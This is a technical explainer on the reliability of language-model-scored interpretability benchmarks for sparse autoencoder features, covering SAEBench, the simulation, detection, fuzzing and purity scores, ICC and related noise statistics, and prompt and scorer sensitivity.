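# The reliability of interpretability benchmarks scored by language models: prompt sensitivity, generation noise and cost

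## How a language model grades descriptions of another model's features

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe the internal parts of other language models and then to grade the descriptions, because there are far too many parts for people to go through by hand. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that holds what the model has computed so far about that token in its context. Nobody designed these numbers, and a single one rarely means much by itself. Researchers who studied individual neurons found that most of them were active in several unrelated kinds of context, a property they call polysemanticity.

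A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way round this. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few active features out of a much larger stock. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_D h+b_D,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $h$ is the longer list of feature activations (ReLU turns negative values into zero), and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$ from $h$. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$, whose first term penalises poor reconstruction and whose second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises activity in $h$. Each entry of $h$ is one feature's activation, which is zero on most tokens and positive on a few. A trained SAE's full set of features is its dictionary, and public dictionaries range from about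 4,000 to a million features. Later designs, such as TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, change the activation function or the loss but have the same aim.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "watermelon" in sentences about the retail price of a luxury variety, a craving during pregnancy and Oklahoma's state vegetable. Most readers would call it the watermelon feature. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not label its features, so a person or a model has to look at the examples and write a label, which may be wrong or too broad.

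Researchers want features like this so that they can see what information a model holds at a given point, trace how it reaches an answer, or steer its behaviour by turning a feature up. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers use measurable substitutes. One of the most common is whether a plain-language description of a feature lets a reader predict when the feature is active.

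### Explain, then score

The usual procedure has four steps, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave the explainer, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B), forty 32-token passages on which the feature was active. They marked the active tokens and listed their strengths after each passage, and the explainer returned a short description. Next, a scorer, also a language model, used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other passages. Finally, they compared the predictions with the recorded activations to get the autointerp score, which is the degree of agreement between the two.

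The scorer has no access to the feature, only to a description of one or two English sentences. Anything it gets right beyond luck and general knowledge must come from that description, so the exercise tests the description. People also call the scorer "the judge", which is slightly misleading because, in the most common forms of the test, the scorer's own answers are checked against the recorded activations.

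### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

Simulation is the oldest of the scores. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 and then predict each neuron's activity from the description. The scorer predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

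$$r=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

A perfect description used by a perfect scorer gets a score of 1, and predictions unrelated to the true activations get about 0. To grade descriptions of SAE features, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and rescales the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes the description from five of the twenty most strongly activating fragments. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones.

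Implementations of simulation vary. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) defines simulation at the level of tokens, but the prompt it prints has the scorer return one number per text. Its simulation results may therefore rest on a coarser task than the original simulation task.

In work first posted in 2024, Paulo and colleagues proposed detection and fuzzing as cheaper tests of a description. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activity is between on and off. A good description should therefore work as a classifier that separates passages where the feature is active from passages where it is not. Simulation, as people commonly ran it, focused on activating passages and hardly tested whether a description also ruled out the others.

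In detection the scorer reads whole passages and answers 1 or 0 for each: the feature is active somewhere in it, or it is not. With $M$ passages, true labels $y_m$ and answers $\hat{y}_m$, Paulo and colleagues report the accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m=y_m]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Fuzzing uses the same formula, but each passage has some tokens between markers, and the scorer answers whether every marked token fits the description. In one worked example from the fuzzing prompt, the description is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The right answer is yes for a passage with "tight end" marked and no for a passage about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked.

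van der Ben and colleagues report both scores as AUC instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For detection this is the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting half. When a scorer answers only 0 or 1, the AUC comes down to a simple average:

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of positives accepted}+\text{share of negatives rejected}\right)$$

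Accuracy and AUC agree when a test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, but can differ otherwise. A detection score of 0.8 in one paper may therefore not be comparable with a 0.8 in another.

The tests also measure different things. Across 800 descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One feature, described as web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because recognizing a marked link is much easier than guessing which parts of the address activate the feature. Another, vaguely described as verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Its description identified the kind of token well enough but gave too little detail about the contexts.

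Purity runs the other way round. It comes from FADE, an evaluation framework that Puri and colleagues published in 2025, and it measures whether a feature's strong activations are reserved for the concept in the description. A language model rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 according to how clearly it expresses the concept, and the evaluator discards the 1s. That leaves passages that express the concept and passages that do not. The evaluator then sorts them by how strongly the feature is active and computes the average precision:

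$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k} c_k\,\text{prec}(k)$$

$P$ is the number of passages that express the concept, $c_k$ is 1 if the passage in position $k$ expresses it and 0 otherwise, and $\text{prec}(k)$ is the share of the first $k$ passages that express it. For example, if five passages are ranked by activation, strongest first, and the first, second and fourth are about watermelons, the precisions at those positions are 1, 1 and 3/4. Purity is their mean, 0.92. Van der Ben and colleagues state at one point that purity needs no language model, but their procedure uses one to rate the passages. The term "judge" is apt here because the language model's ratings determine which passages count as expressing the concept, while the feature's activations determine their order.

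In 2024 the research group EleutherAI described another type of test, in which a model writes new passages from the description and the test counts how many activate the feature. Prompt sensitivity is how much a score changes when only the wording of a prompt or description changes. Feature sensitivity is a property of the feature, not of the grading. It is how often a feature is active on new text that resembles its known activating examples, and Tian and colleagues measure it without using a description.

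### SAEBench's protocol, with one feature worked through

SAEBench is the standard suite for comparing SAEs. Only one of its eight evaluations, automated interpretability, relies on a language-model judge, and it is a form of detection. Karvonen and colleagues draw 1,000 features at random from those that are active at all, record their activations over 2 million tokens of text, and use gpt4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write and score the descriptions.

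Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in the most detail, in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. For each feature, the procedure collects 29 windows of three kinds. Each window has 21 tokens, with one in the center and ten on each side.

| Kind of window | How the procedure picks it | To the explainer | To the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | Around the feature's highest activations, without overlap | 10 | 2 |
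| Weighted | At random, in proportion to activation, leaving out values as high as the top windows | 5 | 2 |
| Random | Uniformly from all positions in the text | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 15 | 14 |

The explainer receives its fifteen windows with the active tokens in brackets. The scorer receives its fourteen in shuffled order without brackets, and answers with the numbers of the windows where it predicts the feature is active, or "None". A window counts as truly active if the feature's activation on any token exceeds 1% of the highest activation found in the top windows. A randomly chosen window therefore also counts as active if it passes this threshold, though that will seldom happen for a rare feature.

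In an example with invented numbers and verdicts, the watermelon feature's highest activation is 40, which puts the threshold at 0.4. After reading fifteen windows, the explainer describes the feature as "References to watermelons, as food or as a crop." The scorer then gets the fourteen test windows.

Both top windows contain the word "watermelon", and the scorer lists both. It also lists one of the two weighted windows, a sorbet recipe that names the fruit. The other weighted window is about pickling melon rind and never uses the word. The feature is weakly active there, at 3, well above the threshold, but the scorer leaves the window out. The feature is inactive in all ten random windows. The scorer correctly leaves out nine of them but wrongly lists one that describes a summer fruit stall.

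That makes three correct verdicts out of four on the active windows and nine out of ten on the silent ones:

$$\text{score}=\frac{3+9}{14}=\frac{12}{14}\approx 0.857$$

The same verdicts give an AUC of $(0.75+0.90)/2=0.825$. Every verdict is worth one fourteenth, about 0.07, so a single feature can only land on one of fifteen values. SAEBench's figure for a whole dictionary is the mean of these accuracies over the features it sampled:

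$$\text{autointerp}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{f=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{14}\sum_{m=1}^{14}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{f,m}=y_{f,m}]\right),\qquad N=1000$$

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured a mean score of 0.839 on a 65,000-feature dictionary from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. This mean is a guide to the usual range of scores.

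The score doesn't show why the window was missed. The description may have been too narrow, in which case "watermelons and other melons" would have caught it. The feature may have no tidy meaning at its weaker activations, so that no short sentence would have worked. Or the scorer may have misapplied an adequate description. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) makes this objection to the whole explain-then-score approach, arguing that it is hard to separate the writing and grading of descriptions from the interpretability of the features themselves.

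### What researchers use the scores for

The scores matter most when researchers use them to compare dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs across three language models and ranked them by their SAEBench scores. Chanin explains that progress on SAEs comes from many small changes, such as a different sparsity penalty or activation function. Researchers test these changes on benchmarks like SAEBench and build on whichever variant wins, so an unreliable benchmark misdirects their work. Karvonen and colleagues note that it has often been difficult to tell designs apart using automated interpretability.

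Researchers can also compare scores on the same features while varying the explainer, its prompt or the examples it receives. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a stronger model, did not score much higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B. They also suggest using scores as feedback to train better explainers.

Researchers also use scores to choose which features to study. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that steering a model, tracing its circuits and inspecting features by hand all depend on selecting particular features. Tian and colleagues, for instance, included only features with an autointerp score of at least 0.9 in their study with human raters. A dictionary's average pools 14,000 verdicts, but a cut-off like this applies to each feature separately. Under SAEBench's protocol, a feature meets it only if at least thirteen of its fourteen verdicts are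 correct.

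## What it means for a score to be reliable

Rerunning SAEBench's test on the watermelon feature with another random seed may change the score from 12/14 to 10/14, even though the feature is the same, because the program picks different windows and the explainer words its description a little differently. Whether that difference matters depends on what the score is for. Researchers measure this variation with several statistics that are easy to confuse.

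### Reliability, validity and discriminability

A score is reliable if a second measurement of the same thing gives the same result. It is valid if it tracks the quality its users care about, in this case how understandable a feature or a dictionary is. It is discriminating if the real differences between the things being compared are larger than its noise. Chanin also asks that a benchmark's score rise as an SAE trains, and that its ranking of SAEs stay the same when someone changes a setting that shouldn't matter.

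A second measurement may put the same questions to the judge again, use a new draw (another random selection of text examples), or switch to another corpus. If the corpus changes, a changed score is not necessarily noise. The watermelon feature could do badly on a collection of source code because programmers seldom write about fruit. van der Ben and colleagues allow for this in their comparison of corpora, but point out that it can hardly explain poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text.

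None of the three properties guarantees another. A score that adds up all the digits in an SAE's weights would be reliable, because it comes out the same every time, and discriminating, because it differs from one dictionary to the next, but it would have nothing to do with meaning. Chanin notes that any arbitrary but repeatable function of the features would pass the tests for noise and discriminability. In a milder case from the same audit, Chanin shuffled the rows of an SAE's decoder, the matrix that turns feature activations back into an activation vector. This ruined the reconstruction, but the mean autointerp score stayed at 0.790 because the test depends only on when features are active. The score may still be valid for descriptions of activity, but not for the SAE as a whole.

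A score that gave every dictionary 0.8 would be perfectly reliable but wouldn't discriminate between them. More commonly, a score is valid but discriminates poorly, which happens when most results are close to the maximum. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, and measured each SAE's true quality by how closely its learned directions matched the known ones. Sparse probing, one of the benchmarks, trains a simple classifier on a handful of SAE features to detect a known feature. Its accuracy rose with true quality (rank correlation 0.49 when the classifier used sixteen features), but it was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The autointerp score can't be tested this way because synthetic features come with no text for an explainer to read.

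If a score equals the true quality plus a large random error, its average over a hundred runs would be accurate, but a single run would be almost uninformative. So van der Ben and colleagues' claim that reliability is a precondition for validity holds for scores from single runs, which are what most people use. How much noise matters also depends on the size of the differences being measured. A score that moves by 0.05 between runs easily separates dictionaries that lie 0.5 apart. In Chanin's audit, a benchmark called spurious correlation removal varied about twice as much between seeds as the autointerp score did, yet had the better signal-to-noise ratio on four very different dictionaries.

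### One feature or a whole dictionary

A score can belong to a single feature or to a dictionary, and one can be reliable when the other is not. If each of a feature's fourteen verdicts in SAEBench were independent and had a 0.84 chance of being right, the standard deviation of one feature's score from run to run would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84\times0.16}{14}}\approx0.098$$

Averaging over 1,000 features divides this by $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$, which leaves about 0.003. These figures are rough because some windows are harder to judge than others, and features also differ. The division by 32 requires only that the features' errors be independent. A stricter scoring prompt lowers every score, so its effect does not average out.

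Comparing two SAE designs requires a reliable mean score, but choosing features to steer a model with requires reliable scores for single features, which a reliable mean doesn't guarantee. With fourteen verdicts per feature, passing a cut-off of 0.9 takes at least thirteen correct ones. On the same assumptions, a feature with a true score of 0.84 would pass in about 32% of runs, and a feature with a true score of 0.95 would fail in about 15%.

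### Noise in a dictionary's score

The simplest statistic for repeated scores is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation $s$ divided by the mean:

$$\text{CV}=\frac{s}{\bar{x}}$$

Suppose five evaluations of one dictionary, each with a different seed, give 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.85. The mean is 0.83, $s$ is 0.016 and the CV is 1.9%. Dividing $s$ by the mean lets us compare evaluations with different scales, but only makes sense if the scale has a real zero, as *Assessing repeatability and reproducibility of Anterior Active Rhinomanometry (AAR) in children* (2020) cautions for medical measurements. On an AUC scale, guessing scores 0.5, so if the five scores were AUCs, $s$ would be 4.8% of the mean's distance above guessing. A small mean also inflates the CV. Two of the evaluations Chanin audited had standard deviations of 0.021 and 0.022, but CVs of 23% and 6%, because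 their means were 0.09 and 0.35.

To decide between two dictionaries, a researcher needs to know how large a gap noise alone could produce. Chanin derives a minimum reliable difference for this. If each score has reseed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and the two runs are independent, the gap $\Delta$ between them has variance $2\sigma^2$. Nobody knows $\sigma$ exactly, so the estimate $s$ from five reseeds stands in for it, and the threshold comes from Student's $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom:

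$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,\,4}\;s\sqrt{2}=2.776\times1.414\times s\approx3.93\,s$$

If the two dictionaries were equally good, a gap this large would turn up in about 5% of comparisons. The multiplier would be only 2.77 if $\sigma$ were known. It is larger here because the noise is estimated from just five runs, which leaves a 95% interval for $\sigma$ of about $0.6s$ to $2.9s$.

Averaging $S$ seeds for each dictionary lowers the threshold:

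$$|\Delta|^*_S=t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\;s\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

| Seeds per dictionary | Multiplier of $s$ | Threshold when $s=0.016$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (with $s$ from five earlier reseeds) | 3.93 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.023 |

Chanin gives the multipliers for three and five seeds as roughly 1.6 and 1.0, but those figures leave out the $\sqrt{2}$ in the formula, so a researcher using them could declare a winner on too small a difference. The threshold applies only to the SAE on which $s$ was measured, since Chanin found that reseed noise differed by up to a factor of two between SAEs. It also covers only the noise from repeated evaluation, not the variation added by training the same design again from another starting point.

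### Noise in the scores of single features

For single features the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If scores vary across features with a standard deviation of 0.12, and across reruns of the same feature with a standard deviation of 0.06, the ICC is $0.0144/(0.0144+0.0036)=0.80$. An ICC of 0.50 means that the noise has as much variance as the features do. Van der Ben and colleagues follow a common guideline in which values below 0.50 are poor, values from 0.50 to 0.75 are moderate, and values of 0.75 or more are good.

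These labels are conventions, and the rhinomanometry study uses a different set, in which 0.45 counts as moderate. A simulation of sports tests, *How many athletes are enough?* (2026), found that when the true ICC is exactly 0.90, the boundary between "good" and "excellent", about half of all samples get the wrong label, even with 100 athletes. It recommends reporting the size of the error in the test's units alongside the ICC.

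There are also three versions of the ICC for single scores, and they can disagree completely. Imagine that features A, B and C score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in one run and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in the next. Every score has dropped by 0.2 and the order is unchanged. The consistency version ignores a shift that all features share, and gives 1.00. The absolute-agreement version counts the shift as error and gives 0.33. The one-way version compares the mean square between features, $MS_B$, with the mean square within features, $MS_W$, over $k$ runs:

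$$\text{ICC}(1)=\frac{MS_B-MS_W}{MS_B+(k-1)\,MS_W}=\frac{0.02-0.02}{0.02+0.02}=0$$

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) show in *Intraclass correlation* that the one-way version estimates neither of the other two quantities when all the scores in a run shift together, and they advise against using it in that case. A large enough shift makes the estimate negative, although the true share of variance cannot be negative. Van der Ben and colleagues use the one-way version for their five draws and interpret a negative value as less consistency than chance would give. But on Pythia-160M, the smaller of their two models, the mean simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across those draws, so some of the apparent disagreement about features may come from a shift in all the scores.

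Researchers who only want the best few features can check whether two runs put the same ones on top. If each run yields a list of its top $k$ features and $m$ features are on both lists, the Jaccard overlap is $m$ divided by the number of different features on the two lists together:

$$J_k=\frac{m}{2k-m},\qquad J_k^{\text{chance}}=\frac{k}{2N-k},\qquad \text{lift}=\frac{J_k}{J_k^{\text{chance}}}$$

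Two random lists of $k$ features drawn from the same $N$ share $k^2/N$ features on average, and the chance level is calculated from this average. With 250 features and lists of ten, the chance level is $10/490\approx0.020$. Lists with four features in common have an overlap of $4/16=0.25$ and a lift of about 12. Identical lists have a lift of 49, so a large lift can still be well short of full agreement.

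Lift is a coarse measure when two runs share few features. One shared feature out of ten already gives a lift of 2.6, above the $2\times$ pass mark that van der Ben and colleagues suggest. A single pair of runs is therefore poor evidence, and they average over all pairs. Ties are also a problem, because a detection score can take only a few values. When thirty features share the top score, the tie-breaking rule determines which ten make the list.

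### When all the features score alike

The ICC is a ratio, so it can be low because the noise is large or because the features hardly differ. Statisticians call the second case range restriction. If the rerun noise stays at 0.06, as in the example above, but the features differ by only 0.02 instead of 0.12, the ICC falls from 0.80 to 0.10, even though the instrument is just as precise.

A similar thing happened with the detection scores that van der Ben and colleagues collected on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They report an ICC of 0.07 across draws and 0.93 across paraphrases of the descriptions. Together with their standard deviations, these figures imply that the noise was almost the same in both experiments, about 0.047 across draws and 0.043 across paraphrases. The ICCs differ mainly because the spread between features was about 0.013 in the first experiment and 0.15 in the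 second. The low ICC does mean that one draw can't rank the features reliably, since the noise is more than three times the spread, but it doesn't show that new draws change a detection score more than new wording does.

A narrow spread of scores also lowers the ICC for judges in other fields. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* (2026) reports an ICC of −0.12 between two AI raters for one medical model, and attributes it to both raters scoring nearly all of that model's answers near the top of the scale. A wide spread raises the ICC. *Critical evaluation of the reliability of DNA methylation probes* (2023) describes a probe with an ICC of 0.81 whose duplicate readings could differ by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The people in the sample differed so much that this error barely lowered the ICC.

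In the Stroop task, a psychology test, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word names another colour. Nearly every experiment finds this effect, yet a person's own score often changes a good deal on a second test. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) drew attention to this pattern in *The reliability paradox*, and *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* (2022) explains how it can arise. When people differ little from one another, the average effect is easier to detect but individuals are harder to tell apart. Similarly, when all the features in a dictionary score about 0.84, their mean is easy to estimate but their ranking is mostly noise.

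It would be wrong to conclude that noisy single-feature scores are harmless in comparisons of dictionaries. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) argues that poor reliability also weakens measured differences between groups. Van der Ben and colleagues compare SAE designs with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two means divided by the spread of the single-feature scores. Noise widens that spread and shrinks the result:

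$$d_{\text{observed}}=d_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{ICC}}$$

With an ICC of 0.25, a true effect of 0.4 shows up as 0.2, even if both means are exactly right.

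## Prompt sensitivity: how wording and choice of model move the score

Papers that score similar dictionaries seldom use the same prompts or models, and either difference can change the scores. A researcher can reword a feature's description without changing its meaning, reword the scorer's instructions, use a different explainer model to write the description, or use a different scorer model to evaluate it. Only the first two changes test prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because a new explainer may produce a description with a different meaning, and a new scorer may be better or worse at the task.

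Van der Ben and colleagues measured the effect of rewording descriptions, and several groups have compared explainers and scorers. The scorer's instructions have been studied least. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer and its instructions fixed, and the other groups report no experiment that changes only the wording of the instructions.

### Rewording descriptions and changing the explainer

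Van der Ben and colleagues used two language models, Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) and Apertus-8B (8 billion). Their main SAEs had 16,384 features for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Apertus-8B. They took 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from the Pile and aimed for about 250 active features per condition. To reach that number, they sampled 300 candidates on Pythia-160M and 2,000 on Apertus-8B, whose features are active less often. For each feature, the explainer read the ten passages with the highest activations and wrote a description of one or two sentences. Google's Gemini Flash then scored every description by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

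They changed one thing at a time, including the draw and the corpus, which disturbed most scores far more than wording did. To test wording, Gemini Flash wrote three paraphrases of each description, with instructions to keep the exact meaning, and scored all four versions on the same passages. To test the explainer, GPT-4o-mini wrote a second set of descriptions from the same ten passages. These are the resulting ICCs, with 95% intervals:

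| Change | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded description | Pythia-160M | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.93) | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.90) | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.50) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.75) |
| Reworded description | Apertus-8B | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.96) | 0.93 (0.89 to 0.95) | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.43) | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.90) |
| New explainer | Pythia-160M | 0.57 (0.36 to 0.73) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.85) | 0.30 (−0.13 to 0.65) | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.63) |
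| New explainer | Apertus-8B | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.62) | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.89) | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.37) | 0.29 (0.14 to 0.44) |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depend on how a description is phrased. For detection, the noise between wordings is about 0.045 on both models. With ten activating and ten silent passages, each verdict changes the score by 0.05, so paraphrasing a description moved a typical score by about one verdict.

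These figures may be too high, because Gemini Flash wrote the descriptions, paraphrased them and scored the results. Van der Ben and colleagues raised this problem and ran a small check with GPT-4o-mini as the paraphraser. The ICCs for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87) stayed high, but purity's fell from 0.65 to 0.46. The paper also concludes that the top-ten lists were more stable with Gemini Flash's paraphrases on every score. That comparison looks mistaken, because it pairs Pythia-160M's ICCs with overlap figures that match those given elsewhere in the paper for Apertus-8B. With Pythia-160M's own overlap figures, fuzzing's lift over chance is 17.5 with GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases and 9.3 with Gemini Flash's.

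Changing the explainer lowered the ICCs for simulation and purity most. Not all of that drop is noise, because if one explainer writes "watermelons" and another correctly writes "all kinds of melon", their descriptions should get different scores. The average scores hardly changed, and there is no sign that Gemini Flash favoured its own descriptions. On simulation, GPT-4o-mini's descriptions averaged 0.753 against 0.740 for Gemini Flash's on Pythia-160M, and 0.709 against 0.672 on Apertus-8B. GPT-4o-mini tends to write longer descriptions, so van der Ben and colleagues also tested both explainers with a ten-word limit. Simulation scores fell for both on Apertus-8B and barely changed on Pythia-160M.

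Detection's reliability across explainers is good or very nearly so by the usual guideline, but the top-ranked features were largely different for the two explainers. The reported overlaps work out to one shared feature in the top ten on Pythia-160M and three on Apertus-8B, compared with about nine on both models after paraphrasing. Ties may be partly responsible, since the spread of detection scores across features in the explainer experiment was only about one verdict.

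The rows of the table are also not closely comparable. The paraphrase and explainer experiments nominally share a baseline, in which Gemini Flash describes and scores Apertus-8B features on the Pile. But the baseline's mean detection score was 0.703 in one experiment and 0.617 in the other, and the spread across features was three times as large in the paraphrase experiment. The experiments sampled their features separately, which may explain the gap. The 0.09 difference in means is far larger than any change in mean detection score from a paraphrase or a new explainer.

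### Why fuzzing looks so unstable

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording rather than meaning, and advise against relying on it alone. Their averages suggest another explanation, that their scorer could barely tell correct markings from incorrect ones whatever the wording, so a paraphrase had little signal to preserve. In the paraphrase experiment, the mean fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.53 on Apertus-8B and between 0.56 and 0.57 on Pythia-160M. Guessing gives 0.50. In an earlier study, Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76 for ordinary descriptions and 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random.

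This could be range restriction, in which a low ICC reflects how little the features differ. The ICCs and standard deviations together give separate estimates of the spread between features and the noise between wordings:

| Score | Model | Spread between features | Noise between wordings | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pythia-160M | 0.100 | 0.046 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia-160M | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.24 |
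| Detection | Apertus-8B | 0.152 | 0.043 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus-8B | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.27 |

Fuzzing scores have a narrower spread than detection scores and about twice the noise. With detection's spread and its own noise, fuzzing would have an ICC of 0.59 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on Apertus-8B. With detection's noise and its own spread, it would have ICCs of 0.51 and 0.62. The narrower spread therefore explains a good part of fuzzing's low ICCs, but not all of it.

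The extra noise may not come from the wording either. A scorer that guessed at random on twenty passages, ten correctly marked and ten incorrectly marked, would average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.11, close to what van der Ben and colleagues found on Apertus-8B. They didn't have the scorer judge the same wording twice as a control, so they can't separate sensitivity to wording from guesswork. Their result doesn't show how well fuzzing works in general, since the test worked much better for Paulo and colleagues.

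### What goes into the explainer's prompt

A change to the explainer's prompt affects the score only by changing the description. Paulo and colleagues tried several such changes on more than 500 features, each scored on 100 passages that activated it and 100 that did not, and found little effect. Leaving out the activation strengths lowered the median score from 0.76 to 0.75 for fuzzing and from 0.74 to 0.73 for detection. Asking the explainer to reason step by step left the fuzzing median at 0.76 and lowered the detection median to 0.73. They do not report how the scores of individual features changed.

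Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, found somewhat larger effects. Their framework has three scores besides purity. For clarity, a language model writes passages from the description, and the score measures how well the feature's activations separate them from ordinary text. Responsiveness measures the same separation on real passages, which the model has rated for the concept. Both scores use

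$$G=\left|2\,\text{AUC}-1\right|$$

so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. For faithfulness, the evaluator turns the feature up or down while the model writes, and measures how much more often the concept appears in the output.

Puri and colleagues varied the explainer's prompt on features from Gemma Scope, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Going from no worked examples to twenty raised mean clarity from 0.53 to 0.61 and mean purity from 0.70 to 0.73. Listing activations as numbers instead of marking the active words raised clarity from 0.57 to 0.59 and purity from 0.69 to 0.72. The choice of explainer model mattered more among the lower-scoring models. Mean purity rose from 0.35 with Llama 3.2 1B to 0.66 with Llama 3.1 8B, then to 0.73 with GPT-4o.

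Differences of this size can reverse a comparison of dictionaries. Puri and colleagues scored two Gemma Scope dictionaries with their own descriptions and with those from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Mean clarity came out as follows:

| Source of descriptions | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.46 |

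The smaller dictionary scores higher than the larger one with either set of descriptions. But if its score comes from Neuronpedia's descriptions and the larger dictionary's score comes from the other set, the larger one is ahead, by 0.46 to 0.43. The rankings on responsiveness and purity reverse in the same way. Puri and colleagues say the two methods differ mainly in their prompts and in how they prepare the text. Puri and colleagues also used FADE to refine their own prompts, which probably widened the gap between the methods.

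### Changing the scorer

Puri and colleagues also had five models rate how clearly passages express a concept, using purity's scale of 0 to 2, and compared the ratings with GPT-4o's. The table shows the percentage of passages on which each model agreed with GPT-4o, grouped by GPT-4o's rating.

| Model | GPT-4o rated 0 | GPT-4o rated 1 | GPT-4o rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8 | 22.1 | 20.9 |
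| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4 | 9.9 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0 | 14.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7 | 31.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.4 | 44.8 | 79.3 |

An overall agreement rate would be misleading, because GPT-4o rated about 85% of the passages 0. A program that always answered 0 would match GPT-4o that often, which is slightly more often than Llama 3.3 70B does on these figures. The middle column matters less for purity, because the evaluator discards passages rated 1.

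GPT-4o-mini missed a fifth of the passages that GPT-4o rated as clear cases. Llama 3.3 70B missed only 7% of them, but gave a different rating to 11% of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0. That is about 27,000 passages, more than all of GPT-4o's clear cases. If Llama rated many of them 2, the two judges would be computing purity from very different sets of positives. Puri and colleagues chose GPT-4o as the reference because of its benchmark results, so the table measures agreement with a stronger model, not accuracy.

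Detection and fuzzing seem to require less capable scorers than simulation does. Paulo and colleagues got similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although smaller models gave lower scores. In simulation, Claude's scores were higher on average than Llama's and correlated more strongly with fuzzing scores on the same 100 features (a rank correlation of 0.75 instead of 0.69). Some of the disagreement between simulation and the other scores may therefore come from scorers that simulate badly rather than from the descriptions.

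Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two more recent scorers in *C²R*. C²R is a training penalty that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several features. The researchers sampled 128 features from each SAE, had GPT-5-mini predict which of fifteen passages would activate each feature, then repeated the scoring with GPT-5.

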